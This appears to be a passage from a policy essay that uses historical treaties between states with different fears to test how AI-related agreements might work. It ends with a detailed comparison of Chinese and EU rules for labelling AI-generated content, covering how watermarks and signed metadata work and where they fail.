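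Some treaties set a date for renegotiation. Fearon's model suggests that the parties should then agree sooner, because a state has less reason to hold out for better terms if they will last only three years. It also suggests that cheating becomes more tempting as the end approaches, because each party has less future cooperation to lose. Negotiators can reduce that danger by renewing the agreement well before it expires, which is easier if the parties trust each other's reports of how it has worked.

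## Past agreements whose parties wanted different things

Governments with different fears signed agreements long before anyone worried about AI. The record of those agreements can test the reasoning above, which says that they fail when one side's fear fades, when cheating is hard to see, or when the parties mean different things by the same words. Several of them dealt with propaganda, subversion, stolen secrets or easily hidden weapons, all of which people also fear from AI.

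### Anarchists and the right of asylum

On 10 September 1898 an Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland. Within three weeks the Italian government had invited the states of Europe to a conference in Rome, which met in secret from 24 November to 21 December. Fifty-four delegates from 21 countries attended, according to Deflem (2005), in *Wild Beasts Without Nationality*.

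All of these governments wanted to stop assassins, but they disagreed about who else to pursue. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, thinks Russia, Germany and some others might have welcomed a campaign against socialists and reformers too. But Britain and Switzerland had a tradition of sheltering political refugees. In the 1830s they established the principle that a state need not hand over people wanted for political crimes, as Liang (1980) recounts in *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914*.

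The Swiss president, Eugène Ruffy, instructed his delegates to the anti-anarchist conference in Rome to defend asylum without attracting attention. They were to wait for others to object and then join in, refuse any duty to expel foreign anarchists, and steer the conference towards proposals rather than a binding treaty. But they could agree that police forces should warn one another when dangerous anarchists moved. Swiss archivists published the instructions in 1994 as *Directions aux délégués suisses à la Conférence anti-anarchique de Rome*.

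Only Britain refused to sign the final protocol, which defined anarchism as any act that aimed to destroy "all social organization" by violence. The signatories agreed to ban anarchist organisations and propaganda, to try to limit press coverage, and to make death the mandatory penalty for assassinating a head of state. They also agreed to set up an office in each country to watch anarchists, to exchange information, and to extradite anyone who tried to kill or kidnap a head of state.

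Some of these promises were never put into practice. But the extradition clause spread to other treaties, and so did a standard way of describing faces that helped police to recognise suspects. Jensen considers police cooperation the more important result, though much of it was never in the protocol. Police officials agreed on it at two secret meetings during the conference, arranged by the British delegate, Sir Howard Vincent. Britain therefore did a good deal to make the conference useful, although it was the only country that would not sign. Vincent claimed that the conference prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half, but Jensen says that research has not yet shown that the formal agreements stopped any particular attack.

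Rome was a case of joint action against a third party and, as usual in such cases, it was difficult to decide who the third party was. The British government itself later called Indian nationalists "anarchists" when they used violence. When Germany and Russia organised a stricter agreement at St Petersburg in 1904, ten states signed it, but Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not. Regime type explains only part of that division. Italy was a monarchy whose king had been killed by an anarchist in 1900, but it feared that other countries would send thousands of Italian anarchists home. The agreement was already weakening before the First World War. Early in 1914 Portugal, Sweden and Norway stopped letting their police deal directly with foreign police over expulsions. Portugal had become a republic since signing, but Sweden and Norway were still monarchies.

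Deflem argues that international policing succeeded once police forces turned from political offences to ordinary crime. In 1923 they founded the organisation that became Interpol, without waiting for their governments to write a treaty.

### Radio propaganda

In the 1930s governments could use radio to address each other's citizens directly. German stations urged Austrians to turn against their own government in 1933 and 1934. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, called a conference on the problem, and the conference's *Final Act* lists 37 governments that accepted the invitation. Germany and Japan, which had left the League, were not among them, and neither was the United States.

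The League of Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) required its parties to stop three kinds of broadcast from their territory: those that incited people in another country to acts against its internal order or security, those that incited war, and those that harmed international understanding with statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. It covered private stations as well as public ones.

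The governments that others feared most stayed out of the convention. Italy withdrew its delegation, Hungary withheld its signature, and the Soviet Union signed with reservations, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The Soviet Union stated that the convention created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. In July 1937 a British member of parliament asked whether the government meant to ratify while countries outside the convention went on broadcasting propaganda, and whether ratifying would prevent Britain from answering them (Hansard, 1937). Britain ratified five weeks later, and in January 1938 the BBC began an Arabic service, largely to counter an Italian station. The convention came into force on 2 April 1938 (United Nations list of parties), three weeks after Germany annexed Austria, one of the signatories.

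The convention required reciprocal restraint, but the states whose restraint mattered had not joined. The Soviet Union ratified it in February 1983, with a reservation recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series (1983). East Germany joined in December 1984 and Czechoslovakia in January 1985. By then the foreign broadcasts that most worried these governments came from Western stations such as Radio Free Europe. The clause on internal order applies to true broadcasts as well as false ones, so a communist government could have invoked it against accurate news of a strike. Democracies had wanted the convention because they feared dictators' lies, but it had become more useful to dictatorships that feared news from democracies. The Netherlands had withdrawn in 1982, and France, Australia and Britain had followed by the end of 1985.

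### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer states might find them a cheap way to kill on a large scale. A treaty would commit other countries to giving them up as the United States already had. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the Americans from restarting their programme, and to get credit for disarmament while relations with the West were improving.

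The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties may never develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, and had to destroy any they held within nine months of its entry into force. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

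Before the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to hide a large new weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials raised the matter in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

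The two governments accepted the same rule for different reasons, but only Washington wanted to follow it. As in the earlier arithmetic, a government is deterred from cheating by what it would lose. Moscow had little to lose, because Washington did not want the weapons back and so could not credibly threaten to resume making them. Some former Soviet officials have also said that they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Seventeen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Yeltsin's admission, about twice the 8.7 years of undetected cheating that would have tempted a patient government in the example.

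The United States lost little by signing, since it would have given up the weapons anyway. But a government that gave up a valuable AI capability in return for a similar promise that it could not check would be taking a much greater risk.

### Borders for Moscow, human rights for the West

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and with them Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe. Western governments, at first mainly those of Western Europe, wanted people and ideas to move more freely across those borders. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included commitments on both.

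The signatories of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act promised to regard one another's frontiers as inviolable and not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. They also promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to make it easier for families to reunite and for journalists to work. West Germany obtained a clause allowing states to change borders peacefully and by agreement. The Act was not a legally binding treaty, but each government agreed to publish the text at home.

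The passages on human rights alarmed several Soviet leaders. According to the memoirs of the ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them by saying "We are masters in our own house." Many Americans also doubted that the passages would constrain the Soviet government, and thought that President Ford had given away Eastern Europe in return for empty promises.

Soviet newspapers printed the Act in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to report on whether the government was keeping its promises, and dissidents set up similar groups in other Soviet republics. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77, a human rights manifesto, also cited the Act. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, a court sent him to a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests and exile had forced the Moscow group to close. But the Act provided for follow-up conferences,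 where Western diplomats could raise the cases of people the Soviet authorities had imprisoned.

Helsinki was an exchange across issues. Moscow got its half at once, while the West waited more than ten years for much of its own. It is disputed how far the Act contributed to the fall of communism. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that it gave dissidents a standard their rulers had endorsed and gave Western governments a reason to raise human rights with Moscow. Sceptics point to the failing Soviet economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's choices. Both sides can accept the narrower claim that Soviet leaders underestimated the effect of publishing the Act. A private promise to Western diplomats would have changed little in Moscow, but newspapers printed the Act, so every dissident learned the same thing at the same time. In Farrell and Schneier's account, this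 is how shared knowledge forms.

Other autocracies have had fifty years to learn from this case. One that studied it would probably scrutinize any clause that let its citizens judge its conduct, so the same bargain may be harder to get again.

### When China gave up land

The best evidence that a ruler's fears at home can lead to agreement abroad comes from China's borders. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, examined all 23 of the People's Republic's territorial disputes since 1949. China offered a substantial compromise in 17 of them, and 15 of those compromises led to a settlement. The other two, over its borders with India and Bhutan, did not. China also recovered Hong Kong and Macao without giving up any land, which brought the number of settled disputes to 17. When it compromised, China usually received less than half of the land in dispute.

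| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland (Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Fravel finds that China's rulers made these compromises mainly when they felt insecure at home. He identifies four such periods: after the Tibetan revolt of 1959, after the Great Leap Forward caused economic disaster, after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and during unrest in the western region of Xinjiang in the 1990s. Most of the disputed borders lay beside regions where ethnic minorities lived and the state was weak. A neighbour could shelter rebels or refuse to, so China had a reason to trade land for the neighbour's help.

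In the extreme case, China settled with Tajikistan in 2002 for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains it had claimed since the nineteenth century. It also gave up most of what it had claimed from Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In return, Kyrgyzstan's president promised not to let anyone use the country's territory against China. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, dissolved political parties, closed newspapers and arrested suspected militants.

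Fravel argues against the obvious alternative explanation, that China wanted friends against the United States. He points out that China signed most of the Central Asian agreements before American forces had much presence in the region, and that its military spending did not rise as one would expect if it had been preparing for a contest with the United States. His evidence on timing is good but not conclusive, because the four periods together cover much of the time from 1959 to the end of the 1990s, and some agreements would have fallen within them by chance.

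In these agreements, each side conceded on one issue to gain on another. Insecure Chinese leaders gave up more than secure ones, which complicates the common view that a nervous autocracy is a bad partner. But part of what they got in return was the repression of people who had fled to neighbouring countries, which a democracy could not lawfully have offered. It could have offered the other things that Fravel says such rulers want, including trade and a calm border that frees money and attention for problems at home. Fravel adds that such cooperation is peaceful, but that its source "is not necessarily benign".

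### The pledge on commercial cyber-theft

By 2015 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. American officials accepted that states, including their own, spy on one another for security, but held that a state should not steal secrets to help its companies. China denied stealing commercial secrets. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in May 2014. In August 2015, a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit, newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions.

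On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The wording suited China, which could promise not to do this without admitting that it ever had. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to hold regular ministerial talks.

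The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese state interests. In June 2016 it reported that the number of successful intrusions it detected from these groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. This is an unusually good measurement for an agreement on secret conduct, but the drop has several possible explanations.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. The criminal charges of May 2014 fit the timing better. Xi was also reorganising the army and prosecuting corruption within it, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private clients. FireEye could count only what it detected, so if China moved the work from the army to the more careful hackers of its Ministry of State Security, the count would have fallen even if the theft had continued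 at the same rate. These explanations are compatible, and the threat of sanctions may have prompted both the pledge and some of the earlier restraint.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies in at least a dozen countries. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and the United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods.

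The pledge was an exchange across issues, though it looked like reciprocal restraint. The United States said that it did not steal for its companies, so it gave up nothing by promising not to. In return for China's promise, it offered relief from sanctions and a dignified state visit. Once the United States imposed tariffs anyway, China had much less to lose by resuming the theft. The pledge failed, or at least decayed, because the United States stopped delivering the benefit for which China had signed, not because the two sides feared different things.

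### Information security and cybersecurity

Western governments usually speak of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and data from intrusion and sabotage. Russian and Chinese diplomats prefer "information security". Western engineers use this phrase for keeping data confidential and intact, but the diplomats use it more broadly, to include protecting society from harmful content. A virus that shuts down a power station is a threat under either side's definition, but an accurate report on a minister's secret villa is a threat only under the diplomats' wider one.

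The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which grew out of China's border talks with Russia and the Central Asian states, has used the wider meaning since at least 2009. Under an agreement its members signed that year, spreading information harmful to another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment counts as a threat. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct for information security to the UN General Assembly. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them in submitting a revised version in January 2015.

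The 2011 version asked states to cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. The 2015 version softened this and acknowledged that people have the same rights online as offline, but it still asked states not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. It also gave governments the leading role in running the internet.

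Western governments rejected the code for three main reasons. Its clauses on stability covered true information and would have required them to help silence foreign critics. Its clauses on governance would have moved power over the internet from a mix of companies, engineers and public bodies to governments alone. Western governments also held that existing international law already applied online, so a new code might weaken it. The sponsors never put the code to a vote.

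The sponsors' fears were real enough. FDD (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, dates Russia's campaign for "digital sovereignty" to 2012, when large protests organised mostly online spread through the country. The protests may have made the campaign more urgent, but it began earlier. Russia first raised information security at the General Assembly in 1998, and the code also came before the protests.

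Under the code, both sides would have accepted restraints, but very different ones. The sponsors would have had to stop interfering abroad, at least on paper, while democracies would have had to restrict what their citizens said. This is close to the example in which a rule leaves a democracy worse off by 8 and an autocracy better off by only 5. The same countries could agree on other matters. In mid-2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended that states not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, a rule that both definitions of security support.

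### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The dispute over wording continued in the negotiations on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already covered the subject and had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped to prepare it but was the only member of the Council that never signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) traces Russia's effort to get a UN treaty instead. In 2016 Russia presented a draft convention on "cybercrime" at a forum held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB. By 2017 the draft was about "information crime", and in 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to open negotiations on the criminal use of information technology. The resulting UN treaty's full title uses both "cybercrime" and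 a longer phrase about crimes committed with information technology.

Russia wanted the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. China, Iran and India also asked for extra offences, including some kinds of speech, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. Western states wanted to keep the Budapest rules and extend them to more countries, and many poorer states wanted help with investigations. The coalition of democracies mostly won. The final text requires parties to outlaw hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it contains no speech offences of the kind Russia wanted. Parties must also be able to intercept traffic and preserve data for investigators abroad. On the last day Iran tried to remove several human rights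 safeguards, but the other delegations voted it down. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus in December 2024.

In October 2025, 72 countries signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi, including Russia, China, North Korea, France and Britain. By 4 December 2026 the number had reached 96, including two-thirds of the EU's members but not the United States, as Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, India and Norway all signed during 2026.

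The convention takes effect only when 40 countries have ratified it, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all autocracies, have. After the Hanoi signing, the Global Initiative, a network that studies organised crime, expected that reaching 40 "should not take long". Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that all three countries attached reservations refusing to let other parties take them to the International Court of Justice over it. Qatar also rejects the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming children and intimate images, saying that they contradict Islamic law and its social values. It probably objects to what these articles leave legal, since the one on intimate images punishes only sharing without consent. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations.

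Countries signed the UN Cybercrime Convention for different reasons. Democracies signed to catch criminals and to influence how others apply the rules. Russia signed even though the text lacked much of what it had asked for, perhaps because it hopes to add the rest later. No one can yet say whether the parties will keep their promises. In January 2026 the signatories could not agree on rules for the body that will oversee the treaty. They disagreed mainly over how far human rights groups and other outsiders could take part (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

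### Were the cases picked because they succeeded?

These cases would make a poor list of successes for anyone trying to show that states with different fears can cooperate. Most of the Rome protocol's strictest promises came to nothing, the radio convention left out the worst offenders, Moscow broke the ban on biological weapons, the pledge on cyber-theft eroded within about three years, and the code of conduct never became an agreement.

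The selection of cases may instead be biased toward failures. Historians learn that the parties to an agreement had different motives mostly when the parties quarrel about it, or when a government falls and its archives open. They have little reason to investigate the motives behind a convention on ships' lights that everyone obeys. But many negotiations between unlike states never produced even a draft, and those failures are missing from the sample too. The success rate is therefore unknown and cannot be estimated from a handful of famous cases.

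Fravel's study avoids much of this problem because it covers every dispute, including the six in which China offered nothing. One of the six is Taiwan, which Chinese leaders regard as essential to their legitimacy, and trouble at home has never moved them to bargain over it. In negotiations over AI, too, a frightened autocracy may concede a good deal, but not the thing on which its claim to rule rests.

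### Do such treaties lend legitimacy to repression?

The more serious objection is moral. Democracies that sign a treaty with autocracies may make repression look like law enforcement. Human rights groups and technology companies, which seldom agree, both make this case against the cybercrime convention. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) argues that repressive states are eager for data held by companies in democracies, especially data about dissidents, and that a treaty would give their demands a "veneer of international authorization". About a dozen human rights organisations asked governments not to sign.

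Their legal argument depends on the term "serious crime", which covers any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Parties must help one another collect electronic evidence of such offences, even those unrelated to hacking. Each state sets its own sentences, and Russia's law on "false information" about its armed forces allows up to 15 years. The duty to help collect evidence can therefore cover an offence that the negotiators kept off the list of crimes.

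The treaty's supporters reply that no party has to hand anything over for that purpose. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Supporters add that critics said much the same about the Budapest Convention, which many governments now treat as the model. States that join can also press for safeguards from inside, which is the reason Britain and Australia gave.

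The right to refuse requests protects a dissident whose emails are on a server in Ireland far better than one whose emails are in Kazakhstan, because refusing is optional and two autocracies have no reason to refuse each other. But autocracies could cooperate before the treaty existed, as Kazakhstan and China did in the 1990s, so the treaty may add only modestly to that harm. It adds more in a small democracy whose overworked officials receive hundreds of foreign requests and do not have time to work out which are political.

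Supporters of the convention also point to its checks on abuse. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes two: periodic reviews of each state's conduct and the International Court of Justice. The record so far is discouraging, since all three ratifying states have opted out of the court's jurisdiction and the rules for the reviews are still in dispute.

Helsinki shows that an agreement with an autocracy can also lend legitimacy to the autocracy's critics. The Final Act contained promises to citizens, and citizens used them. The cybercrime convention mostly gives powers to police, so police are most likely to benefit from its prestige. A democracy considering such an agreement can therefore ask who could quote the text, and against whom.

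Russia has submitted a draft protocol that would add extremism and crimes involving AI to the convention, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The United States replied that talks were premature because the convention is untested and not yet in force. Delegates meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. If democracies accepted the offences they kept out in 2024, the critics' case would become much stronger, because the treaty would explicitly authorise conduct that they now fear governments will use it to excuse.

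## Labelling AI-made content as a test case

China and the European Union have never negotiated a treaty on deepfakes, but both now require, for different reasons, that AI companies mark what their systems produce. Both sets of rules are public and detailed, so comparing them shows how far governments can agree on a rule when their reasons for it differ.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and expanded a duty in the deep synthesis rules of 2022. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives an English text. A compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full.

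In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer gave companies until 2 December to add hidden marks to the output of systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) offers companies a voluntary way to comply, though those that don't sign it must still obey Article 50. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed the code by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are not on the list, and neither is xAI, which makes Grok.

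The Commission's guidelines justify the rules by citing the risks of impersonation, fraud, manipulation and harm to democratic processes. China's measures refer to the healthy development of AI, lawful rights and the public interest, and do not mention the Party. But they build on the deep synthesis rules, which protect the nation's image. The Ministry of Public Security was also one of the four bodies that issued the measures (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025).

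### The two rules compared

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Makers of AI systems, and people and bodies that use them professionally |
| Visible label | The words "AI" and "generated" or "synthesised" | Required on deepfakes and some published text; the code supplies an "AI" icon |
| Hidden mark | Metadata; a watermark is optional | Under the code, signed metadata and a watermark |
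| What the hidden mark records | Whether AI made the item, the AI company, the platform, and a number from each | Whether AI made the item; the code also encourages the company, the system and the time |
| Who checks it | Platforms | Anyone, with a free detector |
| Satire and art | No exemption | A less intrusive label |
| Largest fine | Left to other laws | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

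The Chinese standard sets precise rules for labels that people can see or hear. The text of an image label must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, and a video label must last at least two seconds. A sound recording can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

A user in China can ask an AI company for a copy of its output without a visible label. The company may supply one after explaining the user's duty to label, but must keep logs for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-made content must declare it.

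Chinese platforms have to check files for hidden marks. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If it finds none but the user has declared the content AI-made, it warns that AI may have made it. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it warns that the content is suspected of being AI-made. In each case, the platform also writes its own code and a reference number into the file.

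In the EU, by contrast, the company that makes an AI system adds the hidden mark, and the business or public body that uses it adds the visible label. Visible labels are compulsory for deepfakes, which the Commission takes to include realistic depictions of people who do not exist. They are also compulsory for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone accepts editorial responsibility.

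Private individuals in the EU do not have to label anything, even a deepfake they post on social media. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either. The largest ones may still have to label fakes to reduce the risks they assess under the Digital Services Act.

### How marks work and how they fail

A metadata mark is a note stored in a file with the picture, sound or text. In the Chinese format it is a short line of code in which the value 1 means that AI made the content, 2 that it may have, and 3 that somebody suspects it did. The note is easily lost because a screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms often remove metadata from uploads. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted an AI-made video that carried a metadata mark. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

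Anybody can also write a false note, unless companies sign genuine ones. To sign a file, the company's software reduces it to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file, and locks the hash with a secret key. Other people can use a matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The EU code requires signatures. It also requires companies to protect their secret keys unless the setting prevents this, such as when the system runs on a user's own computer. The Chinese standard includes a field for security information and leaves its use to the company.

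A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In an image it is a pattern too faint to see, spread across the pixels. In text it is a statistical bias. Before choosing each word, the program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary at random into two halves, and then leans towards words from one half whenever several would do. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that has the key can count the favoured words. If a passage of *T* words contains *G* of them, the detector calculates

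z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A high *z* means that the number of favoured words is unlikely to be due to chance. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. If a marked one contains 130, *z* is 4.2, and an ordinary passage would contain that many by chance only about once in 75,000 times. A 40-word post with the same share of favoured words has 26 of them, which happens by chance in about one in 25 ordinary posts. Relying on such evidence would lead to many false accusations. The EU code therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

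If someone now rewrites the 200-word passage so that only half of it keeps the bias, it will have about 115 favoured words, which happens by chance in about one in 50 passages. The detector would need about 800 words of such text for the same confidence as before. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure from experiments in which people rewrote watermarked text by hand. Detection then took 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

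Image watermarks withstand ordinary cropping and compression fairly well, but not determined attacks. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) removed watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme, reducing the detection rate of the most resistant scheme to 43%. The EU code requires signatories to test their marks against such attacks but sets no minimum score, and companies can use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist.

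Labelling also depends on the content carrying a mark. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but a person who downloads one and runs it at home can usually switch off the marking.

### Whether a mark leads to a person

The Chinese mark contains a code for the AI company and a unique number for the item, but not the user's name. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025) mentions a companion guide on how to write the company codes. Police who have the file can therefore ask the company which account received that number. If the company has kept a record, it can also supply a name, because the deep synthesis rules require it to verify users' real identities. Police can use the platform's number in the same way to find the account that posted the file. The measures also direct companies to share information about labels to combat crime.

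Under the European Commission's guidelines, marking is limited to how content was made, and companies should not process information about its creator for this purpose. The code allows a company to log its system's output as an extra safeguard, but gives users control over what the company keeps and for how long. A detector that receives a file has to delete it immediately after the check.

European users are not anonymous, however. Investigators can start from a company name and a time, and the company may well hold billing records that a court can order it to produce. Article 50 adds little to what investigators could already find, whereas the Chinese rules provide a reference number for tracing users.

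### Five cases

#### A cloned voice used for fraud

Suppose a swindler clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. Chinese and EU rules both require the company that supplied the voice software to put a hidden mark in the recording. China also requires the company to add an audible notice unless the user asks for a copy without one, which a swindler would surely do. The EU treats a regular swindler as a professional user, who must disclose that the voice is artificial, but swindlers won't comply.

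A phone call does not carry metadata, but it might carry a watermark, since the EU code calls for marks that survive being played aloud and recorded again. If the father recorded the call, European police would have a better chance of finding a mark. Chinese police would have a better chance of learning who made the fake audio, but only if the company had chosen to add a watermark or could find the call in its logs. Fraud is a crime in both places, whether or not the audio is labelled.

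#### A satirical deepfake of a leader

Fake videos made as jokes can do harm. In China, a cloned voice of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, was used in videos to complain about traffic jams and holidays and to deliver vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, and Lei protested about them during the 2025 session of the national legislature.

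In the EU, a professional comedian who makes a deepfake of a president singing about his broken promises has to disclose that it is a deepfake, but can do so in the credits or the description so that the notice does not spoil the joke. An amateur who made the same video would not have to disclose anything. The Commission's examples of satire include an altered image of a politician that mocks his decisions. But the joke has to be evident, and a video that viewers could mistake for news needs the full label.

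In China both comedians would need the full label. If the president were Xi Jinping, the video would almost certainly be prohibited even with the label, because the ban on harming the nation's image also covers labelled content. A video about a foreign president might be allowed. The two rules differ most in this case, mainly because of other laws on content.

#### A genuine protest video that officials call fake

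If a bystander films police beating a demonstrator and the government says that AI made the video, neither rule lets the bystander prove otherwise. An unmarked video could be genuine, or somebody could have removed its mark.

China's rules make the bystander's position worse. A platform that believes it has detected traces of AI must attach a public warning, and the measures contain no procedure for contesting the warning. Since the basic metadata note needs no signature, someone could also add a false note to the genuine video. The measures forbid malicious labelling, but the authorities who would enforce the ban may themselves want people to doubt the video.

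European rules have no official category of "suspected" content. The Commission also lists blurring faces and sharpening an image, edits that people who film protests often need, among the minor changes that require no mark. China's standard is less clear about such edits, since its list of services that need visible labels includes tools that edit images of people.

A camera that signs its pictures when it takes them would provide better evidence. It can do this with Content Credentials, which are metadata about a file's origin, history and modification, based on an open standard called C2PA. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls them tamperproof, but although changing them leaves a trace, anyone can delete them. A signed original would rebut the government's claim but might also help the government find the person who took the picture.

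#### Unmarked foreign propaganda

A foreign intelligence service could run its own AI model that doesn't mark its output and post fake videos and comments during an election. Article 50 binds anyone abroad who knowingly spreads deepfakes in the EU, but the Commission can hardly fine a foreign spy agency. Most of the comments would also be too short to watermark reliably.

China's rule goes further on paper, because its platforms have to look for traces of AI in videos that nobody has marked or declared. This check finds only the AI content that a platform's software can recognise, and it may wrongly put warnings on genuine videos. It could not detect propaganda that people had written themselves.

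Both rules also leave out their own side's covert work abroad. China's measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. Labelling therefore does little about the foreign interference that each government says it fears.

#### Sexual imagery of a real person

An AI-made nude picture of a classmate is as illegal with a correct label as without one in both the EU and China. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That is more than twice the largest fine for failing to label a deepfake. China forbids generative AI services to produce obscene content, and its civil code protects people from digital fabrication of their likeness.

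The reasons for the bans differ, which would matter if the person in the picture had consented. Chinese law would still forbid the service from making an obscene picture, while the European ban on nudification tools exists to protect people who have not consented.

### What a common standard could cover

The two rules are most similar on fraud and sexual images, where other laws already forbid the conduct and the label adds only some evidence. They differ on satire and protest, where somebody has to judge what a speaker meant or whether a video is real. A common standard would have to avoid such judgments.

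The file format is the easiest part. Digital Policy Alert reports that China's technical guide for images puts the hidden mark in XMP, an existing metadata system. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, only C2PA meets the EU code's description of signed metadata. A single file can hold both kinds of metadata, so a company that sells in both markets can comply with both rules. A shared format could go further and require every mark to state whether AI made the content and which company's system made it, with a signature to prevent forgery. Companies would save money, and a checking tool built in the EU could read a mark made in China. Outsiders could also check compliance by generating a picture with a public tool and looking for the mark.

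Shared detection is harder. Signatories of the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, add a readable "signpost" to each file that tells people which detector to use, and Chinese companies could adopt the same signposts. But an attacker who has a detector can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark, so governments that distrust each other would hesitate to share detectors freely. Signed metadata avoids this problem because anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to forge one.

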